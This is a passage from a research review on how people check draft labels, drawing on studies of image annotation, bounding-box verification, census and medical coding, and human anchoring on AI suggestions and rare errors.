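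These results fit the idea that people judge better when they can compare, but a longer list also contains the right answer more often. In the set with short lists, the top suggestion was right for 40% of the photographs, while the ten suggestions always included the right label. People may have done better simply because the list included the right label. But when people with ten suggestions gave a wrong answer on undamaged photographs, the right one had been on their screen 80% of the time.

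The experiment also included photographs the researchers had heavily damaged with blur, snow or frost effects. The table gives the results for the hard ones, in two sets that differ in the average length of the variable list.

| Display | Right label on screen (30-label lists) | Accuracy | Right label on screen (91-label lists) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
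| One suggestion | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Ten suggestions | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Variable list | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

In both sets the single suggestion was nearly always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw nothing. The difference is clearer in the second set, where the intervals do not overlap. Showing ten suggestions helped when the right label was often among them, but did more harm than showing one when it rarely was. So a list protects against near misses only if it includes the right label. Otherwise, people see ten wrong labels and may find any of them acceptable.

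These cases were deliberately difficult. Across all the photographs in the experiment, people averaged 41% without suggestions and 63% to 66% with any of the three displays, so suggestions helped a great deal, but the number shown made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the correct label in the WordNet hierarchy. On the hard, undamaged photographs with short lists, people shown one suggestion were correct about as often as people shown none, but their answers were closer to the correct label. Draft labels can apparently replace far-off errors with near misses, which later checkers will find harder to spot.

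Eyewitness research offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers can add similar faces while keeping the suspect on view. In a showup, a witness sees one suspect and decides whether that person is the culprit. In a lineup, the suspect appears among similar-looking people. *Why are lineups better than showups?* (Colloff and Wixted, 2019) tested both procedures, plus a showup with similar faces displayed beside the suspect. People distinguished guilty from innocent suspects better when similar faces were present. This suggests that seeing alternatives helps even when people do not have to choose among them, as on the screen that Beyer and colleagues used.

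Near-miss labels may pass because a checker who sees only one label can't readily tell which features to rely on. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* describes this problem in witnesses who see a single face. A broad head and a short coat suggest a Staffordshire bull terrier, but they fit its American relative just as well, and a checker shown only the first name won't learn that from it. The paper also notes that confident identifications have generally been less accurate in showups than in lineups. If the same holds for labels, asking checkers how sure they are will not reliably reveal the near misses. The parallel is suggestive at best, though, because witnesses work from memory, while annotators have the photograph in front of them.

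Another explanation is that thresholds vary from one judgment to the next. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues, 2017) used a formal model to test whether lineups do better than showups because mistaken choices land on the other faces instead of the suspect. This effect was too small to match the data. The model fit the data better when the threshold could vary, which hurt showups more than lineups.

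An example with invented numbers shows why near misses pass more easily when they are judged alone. Suppose the right label's perceived fit averages 2 and a near miss's averages 1, and each varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. A checker who accepts any label whose fit seems above 1.5 accepts 31% of the near misses and rejects 31% of the right drafts. Someone who compares the two labels picks the wrong one 24% of the time. If the checker's threshold also varies with a standard deviation of 1, both of the checker's error rates rise to 36%, while the error rate for comparison stays at 24% because it involves no threshold.

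The arrangement of a labeling task seems to affect how people answer. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of yes-or-no questions about videos, reports that workers tend to worry when the answer is "no" too many times in a row. Adding questions with positive answers made their work faster and more accurate in a test on 150 videos. In another test, the share of positive labels that were right rose from 77.7% to 81.4% when workers answered the same group of questions for every video in a task. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language without seeing draft labels. Their answers differed significantly depending on whether both questions appeared on one screen or on two.

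### Boxes, where fit can be measured

The fit of a draft box around an object can be measured exactly by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. This measure is usually called intersection over union, or IoU, and the standards of 0.5 and 0.7 in the previous section are IoU values. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A draft box that is exactly the right size but sits a third of its width too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5 with the true box.

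In *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) trained detectors without asking anyone to draw a box. They started with 3,550 photographs and the names of the objects in them. A program guessed a box for each named object, and 43% of these first guesses were acceptable. Annotators then judged each box and were told to answer "yes" if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. They could not see the true box, so they had to imagine it.

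The system kept every accepted box, stopped searching for that object and retrained the detector on all the boxes accepted so far. After a "no", it ruled out the rejected box and every candidate whose IoU with it was 0.5 or more. If the "no" was correct, the true box's IoU with the rejected box was below 0.5, so this step did not rule it out. The retrained detector then proposed its best remaining candidate, and the annotators judged again. A mistaken "no" hurt the search because it removed the area around the true box.

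Five annotators from the researchers' university studied examples of the rule and then checked the boxes. They took 1.6 seconds per box on average, slightly less than the 1.8 seconds in the previous section's calculations. All five gave nearly the same answers when the IoU was below 0.25 or above 0.75. Around 0.5 they disagreed, applying different thresholds even though they knew the rule. One tended to reject such boxes and two tended to accept them, and the average time rose to 2.2 seconds.

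Papadopoulos and colleagues found that 14.8% of "yes" judgments and 8.5% of "no" judgments were incorrect, which they interpret as a slight tendency to be lenient. The wording suggests that these are shares of the answers given. If so, they differ from undercorrection and overcorrection, which are shares of the wrong and right drafts, respectively. Of all errors, 48% involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture.

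The errors did little harm to the finished detectors. The process found acceptable boxes in 95% of the photographs when a simulated checker applied the 0.5 rule perfectly, and in 83% with real annotators. Yet the two sets of detectors did about equally well on new photographs. With real annotators, they scored 45% on mean average precision, a standard measure that is higher when a detector finds objects without raising false alarms. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that most of the wrong answers concerned boxes close to the cutoff. A box just below the cutoff is about as useful for training as one just above it.

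Detectors trained on hand-drawn boxes still did better, with a score of 51%. The gap was between five and eight points in every combination of network and training set that the paper reports. Human mistakes probably don't explain it, since perfect checking gave about the same result as real checking. The gap more likely arose because the rule accepted loose boxes, while the hand-drawn ones fit tightly. The test may understate the harm from loose boxes, because the standard score for this collection also counts a detection as correct at an IoU of 0.5.

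The result is little evidence about near misses between classes. A box with an IoU of 0.45 still covers much of the dog, so a detector can learn from it. But a photograph of an American Staffordshire terrier labeled as the other breed trains a classifier to make the wrong distinction.

The checking took 5.8 hours. Drawing the boxes would have taken 33 hours at 26 seconds each, or 53 hours at 42 seconds each with quality control. These drawing times came from crowdworkers on a different collection. With 5.8 hours of drawing at those speeds, the detector would have scored only 30% to 33%. But much of the advantage depends on slow drawing. At the 7 seconds per box that extreme clicking takes, drawing the same boxes would take about nine hours.

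Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to get more information from each rejection by asking annotators whether the rejected box contained only part of the object, the whole object with too much background, part of the object with some background, or none of it. The answers narrow the search. For instance, if the box contains the whole object, the system can discard every candidate outside it. In simulation, this was the most promising method, finding acceptable boxes in 96% of photographs after an average of 2.5 checks each.

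With real annotators, the five-button version was slower. Choosing among five buttons took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.6 for pressing one of two keys, so the extra detail would have saved time only if it had cut the number of checks by more than a third. The reported times imply that it cut them by only about 11%, from roughly 13,100 to 11,600. The whole job took 7.7 hours with five buttons, and the detector scored the same 45%.

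## What census and health coders showed about checking another person's code

Statistical offices had to check labels assigned by others decades before machines could draft them. People describe their jobs on census forms in their own words, and doctors write causes of death on certificates. Clerks called coders match each answer to a number in a long list of categories so that the office can count the answers. Other clerks then check the codes, and from the 1960s on, several offices measured how many errors those checkers let through.

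Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that error rates of 10% to 20% were not uncommon in coding occupation and industry. Some coders who were given the same answers twice coded more than a tenth of them differently the second time. In an early Swedish labor survey, only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupational groups were real, and the rest were coding errors.

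### Two ways to check a code

In dependent verification, the checker reads the answer with a colleague's code in view and either keeps the code or replaces it. This works like approving or correcting a machine's draft label, except that it is done on paper and a person wrote the draft.

In independent verification, one or more other coders code the same answer without seeing the first code. The office then compares the codes. With three coders, it usually makes the majority's code final and counts an error against anyone who chose differently. If all three codes differ, the office needs another way to decide, such as asking an expert.

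A version that takes less labor starts with only two coders. If they agree, the office accepts their code, because a third coder could not change the majority. If they disagree, a third person, the adjudicator, decides the code.

Hiding the first code took some effort when coders worked on paper forms. An office could mask the codes on each form, copy the forms, or have every coder write on a separate sheet. Lyberg considered separate sheets the best option, especially if a computer did the matching.

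### How many wrong codes the checkers accepted

The best-known figures come from the US National Center for Health Statistics. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (1984) cites studies there and at the Census Bureau in which dependent checkers tended to favor the first coder's work. In some cases they agreed with as many as 70% of the wrong codes, which would be called undercorrection if the draft came from a machine. They almost never overcorrected by changing a right code to a wrong one.

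The 70% is the worst result Harris cites, not an average. Statistics Sweden used 50% as a rule of thumb, and its evaluation shows how much the figure depends on the question. In 1967, three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of 1965 Swedish census forms that other clerks had already coded and checked. The majority's code was the reference label, and an expert decided when all three differed.

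One question asked how each person was related to the head of the household, which takes a one-digit code. In one sample, the original coders made 19 errors in 1,147 cases, and checking reduced these to 9, a cut of 53%. Industry takes a three-digit code and is much harder to code. The original coders made 80 errors in 548 industry cases (14.6%), and checking reduced these to 53, a cut of only 34%.

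Lyberg warns that these results probably understate how well the checkers did. When the three skilled coders split two to one, a clerk who sided with the minority was marked wrong, even though the answer may have been debatable. All three skilled coders agreed on only 86% of the industry codes.

Harris draws the same distinction between easy and hard codes, saying that showing checkers the first code works better for items that need little judgment, such as sex, age or place of birth, than for medical coding, which takes extensive training. This is probably because a wrong age visibly contradicts the form, while a wrong disease code may be close enough to the right one that only a checker who works through the coding rules would notice.

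Even people who know the right answer can confirm a wrong code. Hostetter's *The Verification Method as Solution to an Industry Coding Problem* describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics updated its records of what employers do. The bureau printed the industry description already on file and asked employers whether it was correct, rather than asking every employer for a new description. Answering took about two minutes, compared with ten for the full form. The bureau worried that employers would tick "correct" to avoid the extra questions, so it arranged telephone checks. Of the first 407 employers sampled who had confirmed their description, 97% were right.

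Most of the descriptions were right to begin with, so even a low error rate among confirmations can mean that employers missed many of the wrong ones. In Texas, 47,865 employers confirmed their descriptions, and staff changed the codes of another 2,311 who objected. If 3% of the confirmations were mistaken, employers approved roughly 1,400 wrong codes, or nearly 40% of all the wrong codes they saw. This estimate is rough because the 3% rests on only about a dozen cases out of 407. Employers also objected to more than 5,900 descriptions whose codes staff then left unchanged, so unlike Harris's clerks, they often rejected right codes. These objections did little harm because trained staff reviewed them all.

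### How a bad batch passes inspection

Harris's center used checking mainly to decide whether to accept a coder's work. One coder coded a whole batch (about 2,500 to 3,000 records for deaths), and checkers examined a sample of it. If they found too many errors, the center had the entire batch recoded. Otherwise it accepted the batch, including any errors outside the sample.

Let p be the share of wrong codes in the batch and m the share of wrong codes that the checker misses. If the checker never objects to a right code, the error rate that the office sees is

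q = p(1 − m).

Harris's example has a sample of 90 items and allows up to 7 errors. The probability that the batch passes is then the chance of seeing 7 or fewer errors:

P(pass) = Σ C(90, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(90 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, 7,

where C(90, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 90.

If 14% of the codes are wrong, a sample of 90 contains 12.6 errors on average, and a checker who finds them all will pass the batch only 5.3% of the time. A checker who misses half of them finds 6.3 errors on average, a rate of 7%. That is under the limit, and the batch passes 70.6% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other batches.

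| Wrong codes in the batch | Passes if the checker finds every error | Passes if the checker misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 97% | over 99% |
| 6% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 30% | 92% |
| 14% | 5% | 71% |

Missed errors hardly matter for good batches, because nearly all of those batches would pass inspection anyway. But missed errors also let bad batches pass when the inspection should stop them.

Taking a larger sample does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the error rate that checkers can see. Under an earlier plan for death records, the center sampled 900 items and allowed 45 errors. If checkers caught every error, a batch with 8% errors would pass less than once in a thousand times. If they missed half, they would see an error rate of 4%, and the same batch would pass 94% of the time.

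An office that knew m, the share of errors that remained after checking, could correct for it by dividing the visible error rate by 1 − m. But in the Swedish census, m was about half for one question and two-thirds for another, so no single correction would have worked for both.

### From three coders to two and an adjudicator

For medical coding, the center long relied on three independent coders. The first coded the whole batch, and two others coded the same sample from it. A computer compared the three sets of codes and counted how often each coder disagreed with the majority. If the first coder disagreed too often, the batch was recoded and checked again.

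This was expensive, and the center looked for savings. It tested sequential sampling, in which checkers stop as soon as they have seen enough to accept or reject a batch. In a survey of hospital discharges, this could in theory have cut the number of codes checked per batch from 500 to an average of 61. But errors tend to cluster within a batch, so checkers who start at the first record and stop early may misjudge it. The center could fix that by drawing the sample in stages from the whole batch. However, sequential sampling worked efficiently only with dependent verification, which the center could not change, and Harris explains that this finally led it to look for other methods.

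In 1982, under pressure to reduce staff, the center switched to two independent coders and an adjudicator. An earlier study of death records by Harris and French had found that the third coder usually added little, because all three agreed in about 90% of cases. When exactly two of the three agree, a pair picked at random will agree one time in three. Across both kinds of case, two coders would agree on just over 93% of codes, leaving about 7% for the adjudicator.

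The same study tested how often the majority was right. A code that all three coders had chosen was right 98.5% of the time, but one chosen by only two was right slightly less than 80% of the time. Overall, the majority was right in about 97% of cases. Harris calculated that two coders and an adjudicator would do equally well if the adjudicator was right in 80% of the disputed cases. On these figures, about 2% of the codes on which the two coders agreed would still be wrong. These errors, which the adjudicator would never see, would make up more than half of all the remaining errors.

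The center cut the yearly staff time for measuring the quality of three medical coding operations by 75%. Part of this came from checking smaller samples, such as 90 death records instead of 900. With the smaller samples, a batch with 6% errors had an 83% chance of passing, up from 11%. Harris considered this risk acceptable because the yearly error rate had been steady at around 3%, but noted that a real decline in quality would take longer to detect.

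Majority rule also depends on coders having similar ability. Lyberg repeats an example from a 1974 memo by Harris, in which coders must enter 111 for a certain diagnosis, but a later instruction changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis also appears. Two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote a third who reads both, and the careful coder will be marked wrong. US health officials tested whether poor coders make good ones look worse in this way and found no such effect. Lyberg still thinks it must happen now and then, for instance when a census office issues new instructions that some coders are slow to learn. In British tests of occupation coding, a single expert judged the agreed code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases.

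### Cheap and ineffective, but perhaps improvable

Doubts about dependent checking spread from the US Census Bureau. The bureau made early use of three independent coders with majority rule in its 1960 census, and Minton (1965) documented the quality control of that census's coding in *United States censuses of population and housing, 1960*. Lyberg also cites Minton's *Inspection and Correction Error in Data Processing* (1969), which deals with both kinds of verification, and a 1972 paper by Minton on how checkers' own errors affect sampling plans of the kind Harris used. The planners of the 1965 Swedish census had considered only dependent checking. They began to question it when they learned of the bureau's results, and the 1967 evaluation followed. For their 1970 censuses, both countries used two independent coders and called in a third for disagreements, although Sweden could not afford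 to do this throughout.

By 1986, independent verification had largely replaced dependent verification at Statistics Sweden. Lyberg grants that dependent verification is quick, inexpensive and easy to fit into production, but its weakness is the quality of its results.

Judging by the Swedish figures, this verdict is too harsh if the aim is only to correct data. Checking added a little over 20% to the cost of coding and removed about a third of the errors in the sampled industry codes. Having a second person code everything again would have cost several times as much. The case against dependent checking is much stronger when an office wants to know how good its coding is, because the errors that checkers miss make bad work look acceptable.

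Lyberg also suggests a simple improvement, which is to have the better coders code and the weaker coders check. Offices usually do the reverse. Suppose the weaker group makes errors in 20% of cases and the better group in 10%, and whoever checks finds half of the errors. The usual arrangement leaves 10% of cases wrong, while switching roles leaves 5%. The example assumes that weaker coders catch errors as well as better ones do. Lyberg believes the catch rate is fairly stable, but reports that managers resisted the idea.

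In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (2012), Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues asked again whether dependent verification, the cheaper method, could be made to work. In their experiments, checkers missed at least half of the coding errors, while people checking lists of housing units added 81% of the missing units. Because independent verification costs more and introduces errors of its own, they hoped that understanding how checkers think would lead to better dependent procedures. Beck and colleagues based their experiment with AI drafts on this paper's account of the mental shortcuts checkers use.

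### What carries over to machine drafts

The independent method works the same way when the first coder is a program. *Coding of survey responses* (Svensson, 2011) describes the rules Statistics Sweden adopted for answers that a computer codes by looking them up in a dictionary. At least once every three years, people recode at least 5% of the automatically coded answers in a chosen survey without relying on the computer's codes, and someone reconciles the differences. If the error rate is too high, the office revises the dictionary. The batch calculation also applies unchanged, since it depends only on the number of errors and how many the checker misses.

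The miss rates are a weaker guide to how people check a machine's labels, because Harris's and Lyberg's checkers were clerks reviewing other clerks, and people may trust a program more or less than they trust a colleague. Lyberg also notes that the mistakes of many coders partly cancel out in overall totals, because people wrongly put into a category offset others wrongly left out. A single model's systematic errors do not cancel out like this.

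Lyberg defended the cost of the Swedish checks partly on the grounds that coders who knew about them worked more carefully. The prospect of a check does not improve a program's codes, so checking them can help only through the errors that people find and what the office does about those errors.

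## What makes a checker accept a wrong draft

Even a careful checker can accept a wrong label that is close to the right one, because it may look acceptable when no better label is on the screen. Checkers also accept drafts they knew enough to reject, and there are four likely causes. Seeing the draft may change what they think the answer is. Rejecting it may take more work than accepting it. They may trust its source. If wrong drafts are rare, checkers may stop expecting them.

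An experiment that tests one of these causes has to change that cause alone. Depending on the cause, it can hide the draft from some people, make rejecting drafts more work for some, name a different source, or vary how many drafts are wrong. The influence of the draft itself has the best support, from experiments that compare judgments made with and without a draft. Making drafts more work to reject reduced rejections in one large randomized experiment, but the effect was weak. Marking the draft as AI-generated made people more tolerant of one kind of error but not of another. The rarity of targets has a very large effect on people who search images for them, but most of those experiments involved no drafts.

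### When rejecting a draft takes more work

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of extra work in their experiment with emissions tables, in which each participant checked ten drafts. They varied three things independently, which made eight groups. Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one "incorrect". The first three drafts were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants learned before starting that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus on top of £1.95 for the task. Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, four with wrong drafts and three with correct ones.

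Participants who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong drafts, as we would expect if people avoid work, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. They judged 68% of the drafts correctly, compared with 66% for the other participants. This difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent. The extra work apparently made people more reluctant to reject any draft, without making them worse at telling right from wrong.

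The effect on a dataset depends on how many drafts are wrong. Suppose the typing requirement lowers overcorrection by a and raises undercorrection by b, and a share w of the drafts is wrong. The share of correct judgments then changes by

(1 − w) × a − w × b.

In the experiment, 4/7 of the drafts were wrong (w = 4/7), so overcorrection had to fall by at least a third more than undercorrection rose to keep accuracy from falling. If only one draft in ten were wrong, the same two changes would clearly raise accuracy, but more of the model's mistakes would remain in the set, each approved by a person.

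The overcorrection result comes from very few drafts, and one of them probably accounts for most of the overcorrection in the experiment. That draft, for a table from BlackBerry, was right, but checking it required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on anything the researchers varied. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required knowing the annotation rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. If each kind of error appeared once among the four wrong drafts, participants accepted about a third of the wrong drafts.

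The experiment had no group that worked from scratch, so it cannot show whether the drafts caused the 31%. People who had to find the figure themselves might have misapplied the same rule and typed the same wrong number.

Neither of the other two changes had a clear effect. Participants who had just seen three wrong drafts were about as likely to accept later drafts as those who had seen three right ones. The bonus did not improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to earn. They also note that ten tables may be too few to show the effects of fatigue, and that typing corrections could become more of a burden in a longer session.

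### Trust in the source

Some participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favorable attitudes caught more of the wrong drafts. They also rejected more of the right ones but were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

This is weaker evidence than the typing result because the researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them. People who are skeptical of AI may read tables more closely for some other reason. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey. The rest performed about as well as the survey participants who liked AI, which suggests that ordinary online annotators are closer to the trusting participants than to the skeptical ones.

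In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) directly tested the effect of a draft's stated source by changing only the source and keeping the draft the same. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which the researchers attributed at random to an AI or a person. The score was too harsh for some reviewers and too lenient for others. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the reviewers were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece.

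*AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, in The Educator, describes a "grading fairness gap", which measures how unfair a mark remained after a teacher revised it. When the original score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the score was labeled as AI-generated. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. So the stated source of a score can affect how much people correct it. But a general trust in machines should have led teachers to correct lenient scores less as well, and the results don't clearly show that.

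People also follow drafts when they don't know that a machine produced them. In the parsing experiment by Berzak and colleagues, the reviewers' labels showed anchoring even though the reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had labeled a sentence, so trust in AI cannot explain the effect.

### Comparing answers with and without the draft

Even an experiment that includes a group labeling from scratch can miss the influence of drafts on checkers if it doesn't analyze right and wrong drafts separately. The accuracy gained from right drafts can offset the accuracy lost to wrong ones.

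Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, had people label texts in one of three ways: with no help, with a language model's label, or with the label and the model's explanation. In one task, people labeled sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, they identified the stance a text takes on an issue.

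Megagon Labs, the lab behind the study, reports that people were most accurate on SNLI when they saw both the model's label and its explanation. On the stance task, the three groups did not differ significantly. When the model was right, people were more accurate with the label than without it, and most accurate when they also saw the explanation. When the model was wrong, people who saw its label were less accurate than people who saw no model output, and adding the explanation made no difference.

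These opposite effects imply a simple rule for when to show drafts. If a right draft raises accuracy by g and a wrong one lowers it by h, showing drafts improves accuracy overall only if the share of wrong drafts is below

g / (g + h).

If a correct draft helps as much as a wrong draft hurts, more than half of the drafts must be correct for drafts to help overall. Consistent with this, Mikulová and colleagues found no loss of quality in their Czech experiment, which used a high-accuracy parser.

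The rule also points to a problem with Wang and colleagues' system. A second model uses 150 features of the text, label and explanation to score how likely each label is to be correct, and people relabel only the lowest-scoring items. The better this selection works, the larger the share of wrong labels people see. Draft labels that would help on typical items may therefore do harm on the items people relabel.

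People can be strongly inclined to accept a machine's suggestion when there is no obvious right answer. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose among job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Their choices showed little bias without recommendations, but they followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time. Choosing candidates is a different task from labeling, but the low bias without recommendations makes it unlikely that participants already shared the AI's bias.

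### How far experts move toward a machine's estimate

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a draft moves it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, then sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the pathologist adopted the AI's estimate.

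In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images under time pressure. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much the expert's first answer and the AI's advice each influenced the final answer, because the standard formula fails when the first answer equals the advice. The AI's advice had nearly as much influence as the expert's first answer.

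Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to give advice a weight of about 0.5 when it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, but that people typically give it only about 0.3. The experts became more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they changed a right estimate to a wrong one after inaccurate advice. The paper cites rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields.

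Some of those reversals would probably have happened without the AI, because experts who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer. No group did the second round without the AI to check this. The effect of time limits is easier to isolate, because experts used the AI both with and without them. The AI's estimates had more influence under time pressure. Reversals did not become more frequent, but the resulting answers were further from the truth. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

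### Warning people does not remove the effect

A warning should help if people can correct anchoring once they know about it. *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six analysts who assigned topics to paragraphs of school improvement plans. (P-20 refers to education from preschool through graduate school and job training.) The test extended Choi and colleagues' experiment, in which policy experts had moved toward GPT-4's topics.

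Each analyst labeled some plans from scratch, some with a language model's draft topics on the screen, and some with draft topics plus a warning to be skeptical because suggestions can anchor people's judgment.

| | No draft | Draft | Draft and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Chance-corrected agreement between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

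Acceptance inflation is how much more often people agree with a draft when they can see it. Here it was 19 percentage points without the warning and 17 with it. With only six analysts, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The analysts also worked fastest after the warning, which we would not expect if it had made them more careful. But they went through the three conditions in the same order, with the warning last, so practice may explain the speed. Two of the six had read the warning in an earlier stage of the study, before they labeled any plans without it. That could have made the warning look less effective than it was.

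In that earlier stage, the analysts worked in pairs to list topics. The model had proposed eight. The pair who saw the model's topics without a warning listed eight, three of which matched the model's. The pair who saw them with the warning listed 11, seven of which matched. The warned pair stayed closer to the model's list, but two people per group is too few to tell a real difference from personal style.

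Akter and colleagues found no significant difference in how often analysts assigned any of the 13 final topics. This is consistent with the rise in agreement, because an analyst can use a topic equally often with and without drafts yet assign it to different paragraphs. The experiment does not show how much damage the anchoring did, because the researchers treated the unassisted labels as the truth and did not separately establish which drafts were right.

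Stronger warnings can prevent more errors. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports experiments with software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. Forceful instructions about the software's drawbacks reduced false alarms whether cancers were common or rare, but reduced missed cancers only when cancers were common. People still relied too heavily on the marks in every experiment.

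### When wrong drafts are rare

A checker who sees few mistakes may stop expecting them. The best evidence for this kind of effect comes from research on visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in images. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Checking a good model's drafts is a similar task, in which the wrong drafts are the rare targets.

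*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether people miss rare targets because they get worse at recognizing them or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other items did not change reliably, but their threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. The true shift may be smaller, since less precise studies tended to report more extreme results, a possible sign of publication bias.

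Raising that threshold can be a reasonable response. Suppose that the perceived fit of right drafts averages 2 and that of wrong drafts averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If a share w of the drafts is wrong, a checker who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should accept every draft whose fit is above

1 − ½ × ln((1 − w) / w).

The table shows what happens to a checker who follows this rule.

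| Wrong drafts | Accept if fit is above | Undercorrection | Overcorrection | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | −0.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 1% | −1.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.95% |

The checker in every row is equally good at telling right drafts from wrong ones. When only 1% of drafts are wrong, the checker makes the fewest mistakes by accepting nine out of ten wrong drafts, which is barely more accurate than accepting everything. A project that rewards checkers for overall accuracy therefore gives them a reason to accept most errors when errors are rare. To prevent this, it would have to penalize accepting a wrong draft much more than rejecting a correct one.

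Caruso and colleagues found that rare targets shifted people's judgments more in experiments that told them after every image whether they had been right. In some tasks where people categorize single items without feedback, the effect reverses, and people apply a category more broadly as its members become rarer. Annotators seldom learn whether each judgment was right, so laboratory results may overstate how quickly they stop looking for errors.

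The closest evidence from data labeling comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). Students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. They received no feedback during the main task but knew what share of the images showed cancerous cells. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

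Combining votes made the misses worse. If each person is right about a cancerous cell with probability p, and their answers are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p² × (1 − p).

This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With the students' 48.9%, it is 48.4%, and it is lower still for larger groups. Adding more checkers also won't catch a wrong draft that most of them would accept.

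Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images people saw were test items with immediate feedback, and cancerous cells made up either 20% or 50% of these. When the share was 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels but raised more false alarms. Their expectations of how common cancerous cells were evidently came partly from the test items.

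The researchers also reduced misses after the labels were in. Some participants gave a probability p instead of a yes-or-no answer. The researchers converted it to an adjusted probability f using

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β.

The researchers estimated α and β from the test items, whose answers they knew. A positive β raises every probability, which compensates for people who expect too few positives. They applied this correction first to each person's probabilities and then to averages across nine people. With test items at 20%, the combined labels missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for combined yes-or-no answers.

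No one in these experiments saw a draft, but experiments on mammograms have added a machine's suggestions to the search for rare cancers. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers when the software marked the right place, but many when it marked the wrong place or nothing. They missed 26% of cancers overall when the marks appeared automatically and 32% when they had to ask for them, but the automatic marks also raised false alarms from 17% to 30%. Patterson and Kunar (2024) also describe more misses and false alarms when such software fails, in *The message matters*. These results do not show what happens as a model's errors become rarer, because the rare event in them is the cancer, not the software's mistake.

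Beck and colleagues' experiment is a limited test of whether checkers miss more errors when errors are rare. Participants who started with three wrong drafts saw seven wrong drafts out of ten, and the others saw four. Both groups undercorrected the later tables about equally. But errors were common in both groups, so the result can't rule out an effect when only 5% or 1% of drafts are wrong. It does show that errors don't have to be rare for people to accept many wrong drafts.

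Inattention may also lead checkers to accept wrong drafts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A checker whose mind is wandering may approve a draft without weighing it at all, which is not well described as a lower threshold for acceptance.

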